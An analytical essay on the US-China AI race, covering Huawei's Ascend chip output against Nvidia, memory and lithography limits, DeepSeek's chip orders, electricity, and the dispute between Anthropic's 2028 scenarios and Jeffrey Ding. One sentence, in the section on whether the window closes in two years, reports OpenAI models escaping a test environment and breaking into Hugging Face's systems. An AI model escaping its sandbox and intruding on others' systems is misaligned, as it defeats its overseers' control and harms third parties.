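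When Huawei presented the design in September 2025, it projected that a SuperPoD would beat Nvidia's next rack on compute, memory and bandwidth, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025). The projection is plausible on paper because the SuperPoD has 114 times as many chips as the rack. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. At that ratio, six or seven Nvidia racks would match one SuperPoD.

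Some analysts think Western accounts miss the importance of such systems. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that China may not need each Ascend to match an Nvidia chip if it can combine many of them using optical networks, shared memory and better software. This is a fair criticism of anyone who judges a data centre by a single chip. But a better network only helps a country use more of the compute it already has, and each SuperPoD takes 8,192 chips out of a limited supply. The 950DT is the Ascend meant for the SuperPoD, and all the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 would fill about 39 SuperPoDs.

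### Old lithography and scarce memory

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. Extreme ultraviolet light has a very short wavelength, so it can print the finest patterns in few exposures. SMIC has only the older deep ultraviolet machines, so it must build up fine patterns from several overlapping exposures. Each extra exposure takes time, costs money and adds a chance of error.

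SMIC's best process in mass production packs 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser. Epoch doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030 and expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead in density until then.

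Huawei could compensate with larger dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating), but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch's example, if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. This is probably why Huawei moved from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the newer Ascend 950. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, this change would raise the share of working dies from about 18% to 35%.

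The new chip, the 950, is weaker as a result. Epoch rates it at about 0.5 H100-equivalents, less than the 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* noted the same apparent step backwards in Huawei's published plans.

In the short run, memory limits Huawei more than lithography does. A leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck in September 2025. By late 2024, shortly before American controls on HBM took effect, Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks. Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

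The main Chinese supplier, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in volume. It devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects that figure to reach 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

AI 2027 was right that much of Huawei's apparent strength depended on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C, one of Huawei's earlier chips, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. In 2024, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, despite export controls.

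### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The table multiplies these chip counts by each chip's approximate performance.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
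| Ascend 910C | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | 862,000 |

The total differs slightly from Epoch's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents because of rounding. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or 26 times as much.

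*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) gives a shorter version of the calculation. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the throughput of an Nvidia chip. The combined throughput of Huawei's chips is therefore about one twenty-eighth of Nvidia's, or roughly one twenty-fifth with less rounding.

The "seventh" depends on the type of calculation. Nvidia's current B300 performs 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations as the Ascend 950, but only about five times as many 8-bit operations, which Epoch uses to calculate H100-equivalents. The average gap in 8-bit operations is still nearly sevenfold, because Nvidia will also sell many of its faster Rubin chips in 2026.

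Epoch infers the amount of smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative. But smuggling accounts for a small part of the estimated total, and the figure of 1.5 million chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. Even at the favourable end of Epoch's range, Huawei would make only 6% as much compute as Nvidia.

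The 25-to-1 gap compares Nvidia's annual output with Huawei's. The national gap is smaller, roughly 7-to-1 to 10-to-1, largely because China also has many Nvidia chips. Those chips do not make China self-reliant, however. A stricter count would include only the Ascends with Chinese HBM, and Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times their combined compute.

Huawei has still made a lot of progress. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China. Huawei's expected output in 2026 exceeds the two combined, at least in number of chips.

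### The roadmap to 2030

In 2025 Huawei planned to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, each with about twice the performance of its predecessor. In September 2026 it presented an accelerated plan. Somala and Bye report that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations. That would take the Ascend from 2 to 14 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) in 4-bit arithmetic, slightly more than the 13.5 petaflops of Nvidia's B300.

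The new plan is a substantial improvement, but much of the gain comes from redesigning the chips for low-precision arithmetic, and Nvidia will have newer chips by then. Somala and Bye accounted for the faster schedule and still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind in both chip performance and total output until 2030.

Epoch AI's breakdown shows that more memory will not close the gap either. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei can produce with Chinese memory. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory, but nine times as much compute per gigabyte. Its lead would still be about 100 to 1, because its chips would improve while the Chinese memory maker CXMT expanded.

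Epoch also tested assumptions more favourable to Huawei. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. If Chinese memory production grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei might make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, but Nvidia would already be making several times that in 2028.

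Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processing circuits. Two layers can fit about twice as many ordinary transistors into the same area as one, and signals have less distance to travel. Huawei is trying the technique first in phone chips, where it reports a 54% increase in density. Phone chips are much easier to stack because they are small and run cool. When only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies work, about 1.4% of stacked pairs will have two working dies.

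The first Ascend with LogicFolding is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chips should have stacked layers in 2028, with denser transistors in each layer.

Other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, are expanding. They add to national output only if they can get memory, and Epoch expects them to take a growing share of CXMT's HBM from Huawei. Epoch estimates that Huawei now accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI compute production. On that basis, all Chinese designers together would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 5% of Nvidia's output.

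### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellite images of Horinger, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, provide independent evidence about the shortage. Cottier and Bye used them to estimate the site's power from the size and number of its cooling units. They excluded one zone whose buildings had too little cooling for modern AI servers. Moving fans or water vapour suggested that three of the four remaining buildings were running.

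Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with combined compute equivalent to 81,000 H100s and a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

Horinger alone can't establish a national total, but Cottier and Bye searched widely for larger Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed it. One was the Huawei campus in Wuhu, the city with the "data island". China's shortage is also too large to be explained by a preference for smaller sites. The 907,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, while Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

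The gap between the two sites will not close quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Huawei's site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building for the newer Ascend 950 should open. That is about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

### Running models on Ascends

Huawei's chips are most useful for inference, which means running a trained model for its users. The model first reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer token by token, when memory bandwidth matters more than calculation speed.

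Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around this division. The 950PR is meant for the first stage and uses slower memory that is easier to obtain. The 950DT uses the scarce HBM and can read data about as fast as an H100. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide equal memory bandwidth per dollar. AI Futures' estimate that Huawei's cost is twice as high may therefore be too low for calculation and too high for some kinds of inference.

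Large domains also suit mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's. When the experts are spread over more chips, each chip stores and runs fewer of them. The chips exchange many messages, but most are very small, so the lower speed of Huawei's links matters less.

Liu reported in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that DeepSeek's V4 model would run on Huawei's latest chips, and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of them to prepare. DeepSeek spent months rewriting parts of the model's code with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026). Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

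The largest known order comes from DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported in early September 2026 that the company planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. Сизов (2026), in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, translates the report into Ukrainian, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) gives the same figure. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, neither the size of the order nor the chip model was public, but the translated report gives both. All three accounts rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

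DeepSeek wants the chips for inference. One of Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek had no present plans to train on them, although Huawei had designed and promoted the 950DT for training. DeepSeek wants more of Huawei's best chips than it can get. The memory shortage limits Huawei to making hundreds of thousands of 950DTs in 2026, and filling DeepSeek's order may take more than a year.

In raw compute, 160,000 of these chips equal about 80,000 H100s, nearly the same as Horinger today. In memory bandwidth, they equal about 160,000 H100s, so DeepSeek could serve many more users with them than one would expect from raw compute alone.

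### Training on Ascends

Training a frontier model is harder, because tens of thousands of chips must work together for weeks and even a small part of the system can hold up the rest. Software causes much of the trouble. Nvidia's CUDA, which developers use to program its chips, has benefited from years of feedback from leading laboratories. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

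There has been some progress since. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, for example to make it better at following instructions. The team adjusted all the parameters, which is a real test of the hardware. But 1,000 of these chips have only about as much compute as 760 H100s.

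Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has made a larger claim, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can already support a large training run, though perhaps not one as large as the leading American labs can run.

Public records don't settle how common such training is. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found that Zhipu was the only notable laboratory whose training documents mentioned Ascends. But it found no hardware information for at least 40% of top models, so other laboratories may train on Ascends without disclosing it.

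*DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) describes reports that DeepSeek is helping to shape Huawei's future chips, working with Huawei more closely than a customer usually does with a supplier. Epoch thinks this feedback could improve both CANN and the chips, especially since Chinese laboratories publish so much about their models. It also finds that these laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

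Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips should speed up this learning. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed that the company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. But Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so turning away Nvidia chips leaves China with less compute for now. The policy makes much more sense if Beijing expects a long contest than if it expects a winner in 2027.

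Inference chips also help training indirectly. A laboratory that serves its customers with Ascends frees Nvidia chips for research, just as it would if its models needed less compute to run. DeepSeek's order could therefore help its next training run even if that run uses no Ascends.

### Electricity

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union's total capacity. American data centres often wait for grid connections and equipment, and new transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap", and Elon Musk expects China eventually to have far more computing power than the rest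 of the world, partly because of its electricity supply.

Cheap and plentiful power makes inefficient chips more practical to use and lets China build data centres quickly. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, find that Chinese companies routinely complete a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year. Yet they put China's data centre capacity at 24 gigawatts and America's at 56, even though China has 2.4 times as much electricity. They also report high vacancy rates in Chinese data centres and a limited supply of chips.

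AI Futures Project had argued that the need for energy follows from the supply of chips, and that the United States could probably find enough power for 2027 and 2028. Figures from Horinger support the first part. It uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, while China plans to add an average of 300 gigawatts of generating capacity a year. Much of that is wind and solar power, which rarely runs at full capacity, but it is still far more than the chips could use.

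DeepSeek's planned site, which The Next Web puts at roughly one gigawatt, shows the same mismatch. Based on Epoch's projections for a Horinger building with the same type of chip, 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would need less than a third of that power. DeepSeek will have room and power for many more chips if Huawei can make them.

A shortage of electricity in America could still narrow the gap. But even if half of Nvidia's 2026 chips sat idle for lack of power, the rest would have about 13 times as much compute as Huawei's entire output for the year. Plentiful electricity is a large advantage for a country with enough chips, but China is unlikely to have enough before the 2030s.

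### If the decisive period comes in the 2030s

AI Futures conceded that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s. The reply on LessWrong went further and gave China a "very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in both compute and frontier AI after 2030. By then China might have extreme ultraviolet lithography, and the United States might be short of electricity.

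Epoch AI's findings suggest that 2030 would be too early for this, because Chinese lithography machines would still be in development and the first stacked Ascends would only just be arriving. AI Futures Project also warned that the American lead in AI might shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if the controls were weakly enforced. Chinese-made chips alone are unlikely to cause that, though imported or rented ones might contribute.

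The concession is stronger if what matters is the absolute amount of compute. Epoch's optimistic case for 2030 is 12–18 million H100-equivalents, about half to four-fifths of what Nvidia makes in 2026. Nvidia might make far more by then, but China could train any model the United States could have trained in 2026, and probably much better ones with four more years of improved methods. If AGI requires a certain amount of compute, China may reach that amount a few years after the United States, without foreign chips.

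A few years would matter a lot in AI 2027, where the decisive events take months. AI Futures has revised its timing to put superintelligence as late as mid-2030, which brings those events closer to when it expects China to be strong. Ding, who thinks powerful technologies take decades to change the balance between countries, would place the decisive period later still.

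## Anthropic's 2028 scenarios and Jeffrey Ding's objections

Anthropic places the decisive period much earlier than Ding does. It published its paper on 14 May 2026, while President Trump was visiting China, as ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) noted. The paper describes two versions of 2028, by which time the company expects "transformative AI". Anthropic describes this as a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a vast number of AI systems that each work at the level of an outstanding expert. Ding replied about two weeks later.

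### Two versions of 2028

In the first scenario, Washington has tightened the chip controls, and American models are 12–24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the gap growing. When an American laboratory makes a leap comparable to Claude Mythos, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies. The American lead attracts allies and talented people to the United States, which extends the lead. It also gives Washington leverage in talks with Beijing on AI governance and trade.

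In the second version, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China has put its models to use so quickly through the AI+ Initiative that it gains more from them than America does from its better ones. Chinese military hackers have gained more access to infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across the developing world on older chips, which China can spare because it uses American chips at home.

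Anthropic says the United States and China are competing on four fronts: the intelligence of their models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, which means staying politically stable through economic upheaval. It ranks intelligence first, partly because better models attract more customers. But it thinks China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, had already told a Senate committee that global diffusion was a second dimension of the competition.

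The forecast of a growing lead depends on a feedback loop in which more compute leads to better methods, and the resulting models then do part of the next round of research. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in compute compounds into a durable lead in AI.

Suppose American models were six months ahead in mid-2026. By a rough calculation, American research would have to run a third faster than Chinese research for the lead to reach 12 months by mid-2028, and four times as fast for it to reach 24 months. With equal talent and the 11-to-1 advantage in accessible compute that Anthropic cites, the Cobb–Douglas formula used earlier implies that American research would run 2.6 to 3.6 times as fast as Chinese research, which gives a lead of 21–23 months. The forecast is therefore reasonable if Chinese laboratories learn nothing from American ones. So far they have learned a lot through papers,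 hiring and distillation, and the upper end of the forecast is unlikely unless that changes.

### Amodei's essay of January 2025

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made much of the same argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. He expected several American companies to have that many. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", with a country of geniuses on each side. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

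Amodei thought DeepSeek's efficiency changed none of this. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. He argued that companies use such savings to train smarter models rather than to buy fewer chips. DeepSeek later did the same with V4.

Amodei's distinction between a unipolar and a bipolar world has held up less well. In September 2026 China's official computing capacity was equivalent to about 1.1–2.2 million H100s, spread among many owners. No Chinese laboratory was known to have millions of advanced chips, yet Chinese models were only months behind. The AI Amodei had in mind may need far more compute than today's models and may still open a wide gap between the two countries. So far, the chip shortage appears to have delayed Chinese laboratories but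 not shut them out.

### Whether the window closes in two years

In his reply to the new paper, Ding quoted his 2025 response to Amodei's essay because he thought it still applied. He had worked on AI governance since 2017 and kept hearing that AGI was two years off. He compared AGI to the basketball player Bruno Caboclo, calling it "always two years away from being two years away". Amodei had said 2026 or 2027, and now Anthropic was saying 2028. Ding wrote in ChinAI that he looked forward to the next year's paper, which he presumed would warn that little time remained before 2030.

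The forecast dates have changed less than Ding suggests. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, which is compatible with its arrival in 2026 or 2027. The period covered by Amodei's original forecast also does not end for another year.

AI's record in 2026 weakens the objection further. With Mythos, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 report from the economic research firm Rhodium Group, describes OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own. AI also proved famous mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. People who wrongly predicted in 2017 that AGI was two years away had no comparable evidence.

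These successes don't show when AI will match people at nearly all cognitive work. Computers can check proofs and test code automatically, and Amodei noted that the training behind reasoning models helps most on tasks with objectively measurable results. Many jobs don't have results that can be measured this way. Ding can reasonably doubt the date, but the repeated failure of past forecasts is now a poor reason to doubt it.

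Ding's own record on the pace of progress is also mixed. In his 2023 testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he repeated his view that Chinese language models trailed foreign ones by years rather than months, and he expected the American lead to endure. The lead remains, but it shrank to months within three years.

Most of Ding's argument would still hold even if AGI arrived in 2028, because it concerns how long countries take to make use of a new technology once they have it.

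### How quickly armies adopt new technology

Anthropic says that a government with a new AI capability in targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms could deploy it in "weeks, not years". Ding points out that Anthropic's source for this claim is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He thinks a lot of evidence shows that people have exaggerated AI's role in drones.

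Ding's main reply draws on the history of general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving and spread to many sectors, but they take a long time to bring their full benefits because people must first change the machines and organisations around them. Ding says his book confirmed these long delays for more than ten such technologies.

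In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe, who worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, examine what electricity did for armies and navies up to the end of the First World War. Electricity mattered most in communications, lighting, fire control and factories, not in the rays of destruction that observers in the 1890s had imagined. It spread slowly, partly because skilled people were scarce. The US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while private industry paid about $100 for the same skills. Some of the delay was political, as senior American naval officers resisted radio because they saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

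Ding and Dafoe also argue that such technologies favour countries with a broad civilian industry. Russia pioneered radio jamming in 1904, but it had few electrical engineers and depended on foreign suppliers for important parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans intercepted detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists. This suggests that general backwardness does not fully explain its failure with electricity.

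| Technology | Available from | Widely used by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in American industry | about 1880 | 1920s | about 40 years |
| Radio in the US Navy | 1899 | about 1914 | 15 years |
| Submarines in the leading navies | 1900 | 1913 | 13 years |
| AI in armed forces, if it follows electricity | early 2010s | about the 2050s | about 40 years |

The radio and submarine cases took roughly a third as long as the electrification of industry. Anthropic's examples are also single applications, and a single application can matter long before a technology has transformed an army. For example, Britain's interception of German messages affected the First World War decades before radar existed.

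Cyber operations fit Anthropic's claim best, because a model can find vulnerabilities without new factories or vehicles. Firefox's developers benefited from Mythos within weeks. Targeting and drone swarms fit the claim less well, because an army must also buy equipment, test it and train people to use it.

American practice in 2026 fell between the two positions. Graylin cites reports that the United States planned its operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, because approval of newer models took so long. That lag is far longer than weeks but far shorter than electrification took. War can speed up adoption. Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* (2025) quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who says drones cause most daily casualties in Ukraine. Most armies in peacetime have no comparable pressure to change.

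Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that they studied a single case and that AI differs from electricity in important ways, including its capacity to act autonomously. They project the 2050s by analogy with electricity, and the Iran example already suggests that some military uses will arrive much earlier.

### Whether China would win on adoption

Amodei wrote in 2025 that, even if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. He added that this, combined with its large industrial base, might give China a commanding lead in everything. Anthropic's second 2028 scenario makes a similar assumption about the economy.

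Ding replies that China has a "diffusion deficit". In his Senate testimony, he divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those for producing new technology and those for spreading it. China's average world ranking was 13.8 for innovation, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, compared with America's 26.9. He also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. In his theory, the number of such universities matters because ordinary firms need many competent engineers more than a few exceptional ones.

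Ding finds the same weakness in the armed forces. In a forthcoming study, he measures how far military and civilian industry share research, know-how, infrastructure and investment, and concludes that China lags significantly behind the United States despite its policy of "military-civil fusion". The political scientist Michael Horowitz is less confident about America. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs but the government's budgeting and bureaucracy will delay their use. China might then benefit from the technology sooner despite getting it later.

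Much of Ding's evidence is old. His figures for cloud computing, which put adoption among Chinese firms at less than half the American rate of over 85%, date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. A more recent Chinese analysis, which he translated for ChinAI as *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, supports him on one point. It finds that China's internet companies have consistently spent less than American ones on AI infrastructure and have built up "technical debt" as a result.

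Graylin cites newer figures that support the opposite conclusion. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded over 700 million times, and China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. But a popular chatbot may do little for productivity, many of the Qwen downloads were outside China, and a country with an enormous manufacturing sector can install the most robots even if most of its firms have none.

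Beijing's targets don't settle the matter either. According to Rhodium Group, the AI+ Initiative aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration of the economy by 2027, but the targets are vague and hard to quantify. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and one that redesigns its production around AI might both count towards the 70%.

China therefore has no demonstrated advantage in adoption. Anthropic's second 2028 scenario depends on that advantage and on China having enough compute to run AI throughout its economy. With a seventh to a tenth of America's compute, China would struggle to match American use even if its models were equally good and its managers more eager. The chip shortage thus supports Ding's conclusion, although he gives it much less weight than Anthropic does.

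### Ding's other four objections

Ding accuses Anthropic of offering a false choice between American leadership and authoritarian domination. He is concerned about AI surveillance, but he doubts that importing Chinese technology makes countries repressive, any more than the internet made China, Russia and Iran democratic. He also doubts that the world will divide into purely American and purely Chinese systems. Perplexity, an American AI company, lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Graylin adds that the American coding company Cursor built its own model on K2.5. This is a good criticism of the paper's imagery, but it doesn't show that both governments would have equal access to the most dangerous models.

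Ding partly accepts Anthropic's next claim, that the Communist Party would have had first access to Mythos if a Chinese laboratory had developed it. Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might require a company to report to the government first, but they are unclear about who must report what. Ding also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. He notes that many of the Firefox developers' systems proved relatively hard to break, even for Mythos.

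Ding says that Anthropic's broad language about distillation could harm American developers, and that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it pirated books, is in a poor position to complain. The second objection concerns Anthropic's consistency and does not address how much Chinese laboratories gain from distillation.

Anthropic argues that a close race would tempt companies and governments to neglect safety. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests using a common jailbreaking technique, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures show that Chinese safety practice is weaker, but not that a larger American lead would improve it.

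Ding doubts that it would. He cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which competitors have private information about their own capability. In the model, adding competitors makes disaster more likely when capability is low and less likely when it is high. This result concerns the number of competitors rather than the size of the leader's advantage, so it only loosely addresses Anthropic's claim. Ding argues more convincingly that tighter controls would make it harder to work with China on safety, especially if the two countries one day wanted to use features built into chips to verify an agreement.

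### AI that speeds up its own development

A reader who admired Ding's book commented under his essay that, apart from one sentence, the essay dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Anthropic's whole timetable depends on that possibility. Rhodium Group, which otherwise doubts claims of a permanent American lead, reports that frontier laboratories have begun using their models to speed up work on the next ones.

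Ding gives the example of three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. They had to design the environment in which AI agents worked, specify the agents' goals and set up ways to monitor them. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output. Ding argues that if three specialists at an AI company had to make such adjustments, an entire economy or army will need far longer to adapt.

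The example also supports his critics, because the team did get a working product. Later models will presumably need less supervision, and they could do some of the work of adoption themselves. None of the technologies in Ding's historical account could rewrite a firm's software or teach its staff to use it.

Ding and Dafoe's account of electricity suggests which delays AI might shorten. A shortage of electricians held armies back, and AI could relieve a similar shortage of programmers. But naval officers resisted radio because it weakened their authority, and better radios would not have removed that objection. Some armies will be just as reluctant to give up control to AI, and many firms will have equipment they can't replace quickly. Self-improvement therefore makes a 40-year delay much less plausible, but it doesn't make adoption immediate.

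### Why the time frame matters for export controls

Ding has long argued that the case for the controls depends on when AI will matter. He warns that they could lead China to build its own high-end chip industry sooner, and cause supply chains to reorganise in ways that protect China from later controls. Neither risk would have time to do much harm over two years, but both could outweigh the benefits over ten years or more.

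An example with invented dates shows why. Suppose the controls put China a year further behind for now, but also lead it to make enough of its own chips by 2034 instead of 2038. If AI decides the balance of power in 2028, the controls add a year to America's lead when it matters most. If the decisive period comes in 2036, China already has its own chips. Without the earlier controls, it would still have depended on American chips, and Washington could have threatened to cut it off.

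In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer argues against Amodei that export controls may change the pace of the competition but will not stop the world from moving towards more advanced AI. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* agrees that controls can at best slow and disrupt China's effort to build an alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. That would be enough on Anthropic's timetable, since the company is asking only for a delay of a year or two.

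Anthropic denies that the controls have done much to speed up Chinese self-supply. It points out that Beijing launched Made in China 2025 and its national chip fund years before the controls on AI chips, and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind. The timing shows that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, but not that it would have done so with the same urgency.

*Silent Saboteurs*, an earlier Rhodium Group study (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen 2025), identified five assumptions behind American AI policy, starting with the belief that export controls would throttle Chinese chip production. It found that officials in Washington now assumed the controls would also speed up Chinese self-reliance, and accepted that trade-off.

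Export controls can speed up or delay China's self-sufficiency in chips, depending on what Washington restricts. A ban on selling chips gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on selling chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. For that reason, AI 2027 predicted that strict enforcement would delay self-sufficiency, whereas Ding worries that controls will speed it up. The machine controls had a large gap in early 2025, because Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies service equipment in Chinese factories. Rhodium Group cited a report that SMIC had raised the share of usable Ascend chips from 20% to 40% in a year. Someone who expects AI to matter mainly after 2035 could consistently favour selling China more chips while withholding the machines to make them.

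Lost cooperation is harder to assign to one time frame. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, the two governments have very little time to agree on how to handle it, though cooperation might seem worth little in such a short contest because trust takes years to build. Anthropic thinks Beijing will engage more productively when America has a large lead. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that no worldwide safety rules can work without China, and that American policy has blocked progress towards them.

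Neither Anthropic nor Amodei is known to have replied publicly to Ding. The May paper had already addressed the worry about self-supply, but it did not discuss what would follow if AI took a decade to affect national power. Ding was surprised that the paper had caused so little debate, and noted that many of those best qualified to criticise it now worked for Anthropic or hoped to.

### The dispute over decisive advantage

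The idea behind the two-year window is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. An AI might give its owner such a lead by disabling an enemy's military command, or by improving itself so fast that nobody could catch up. Anthropic avoids the term and says the competition has no finish line. Yet it also hopes to "lock in" a lead before a window closes, so it evidently thinks the next few years could shape all later ones.

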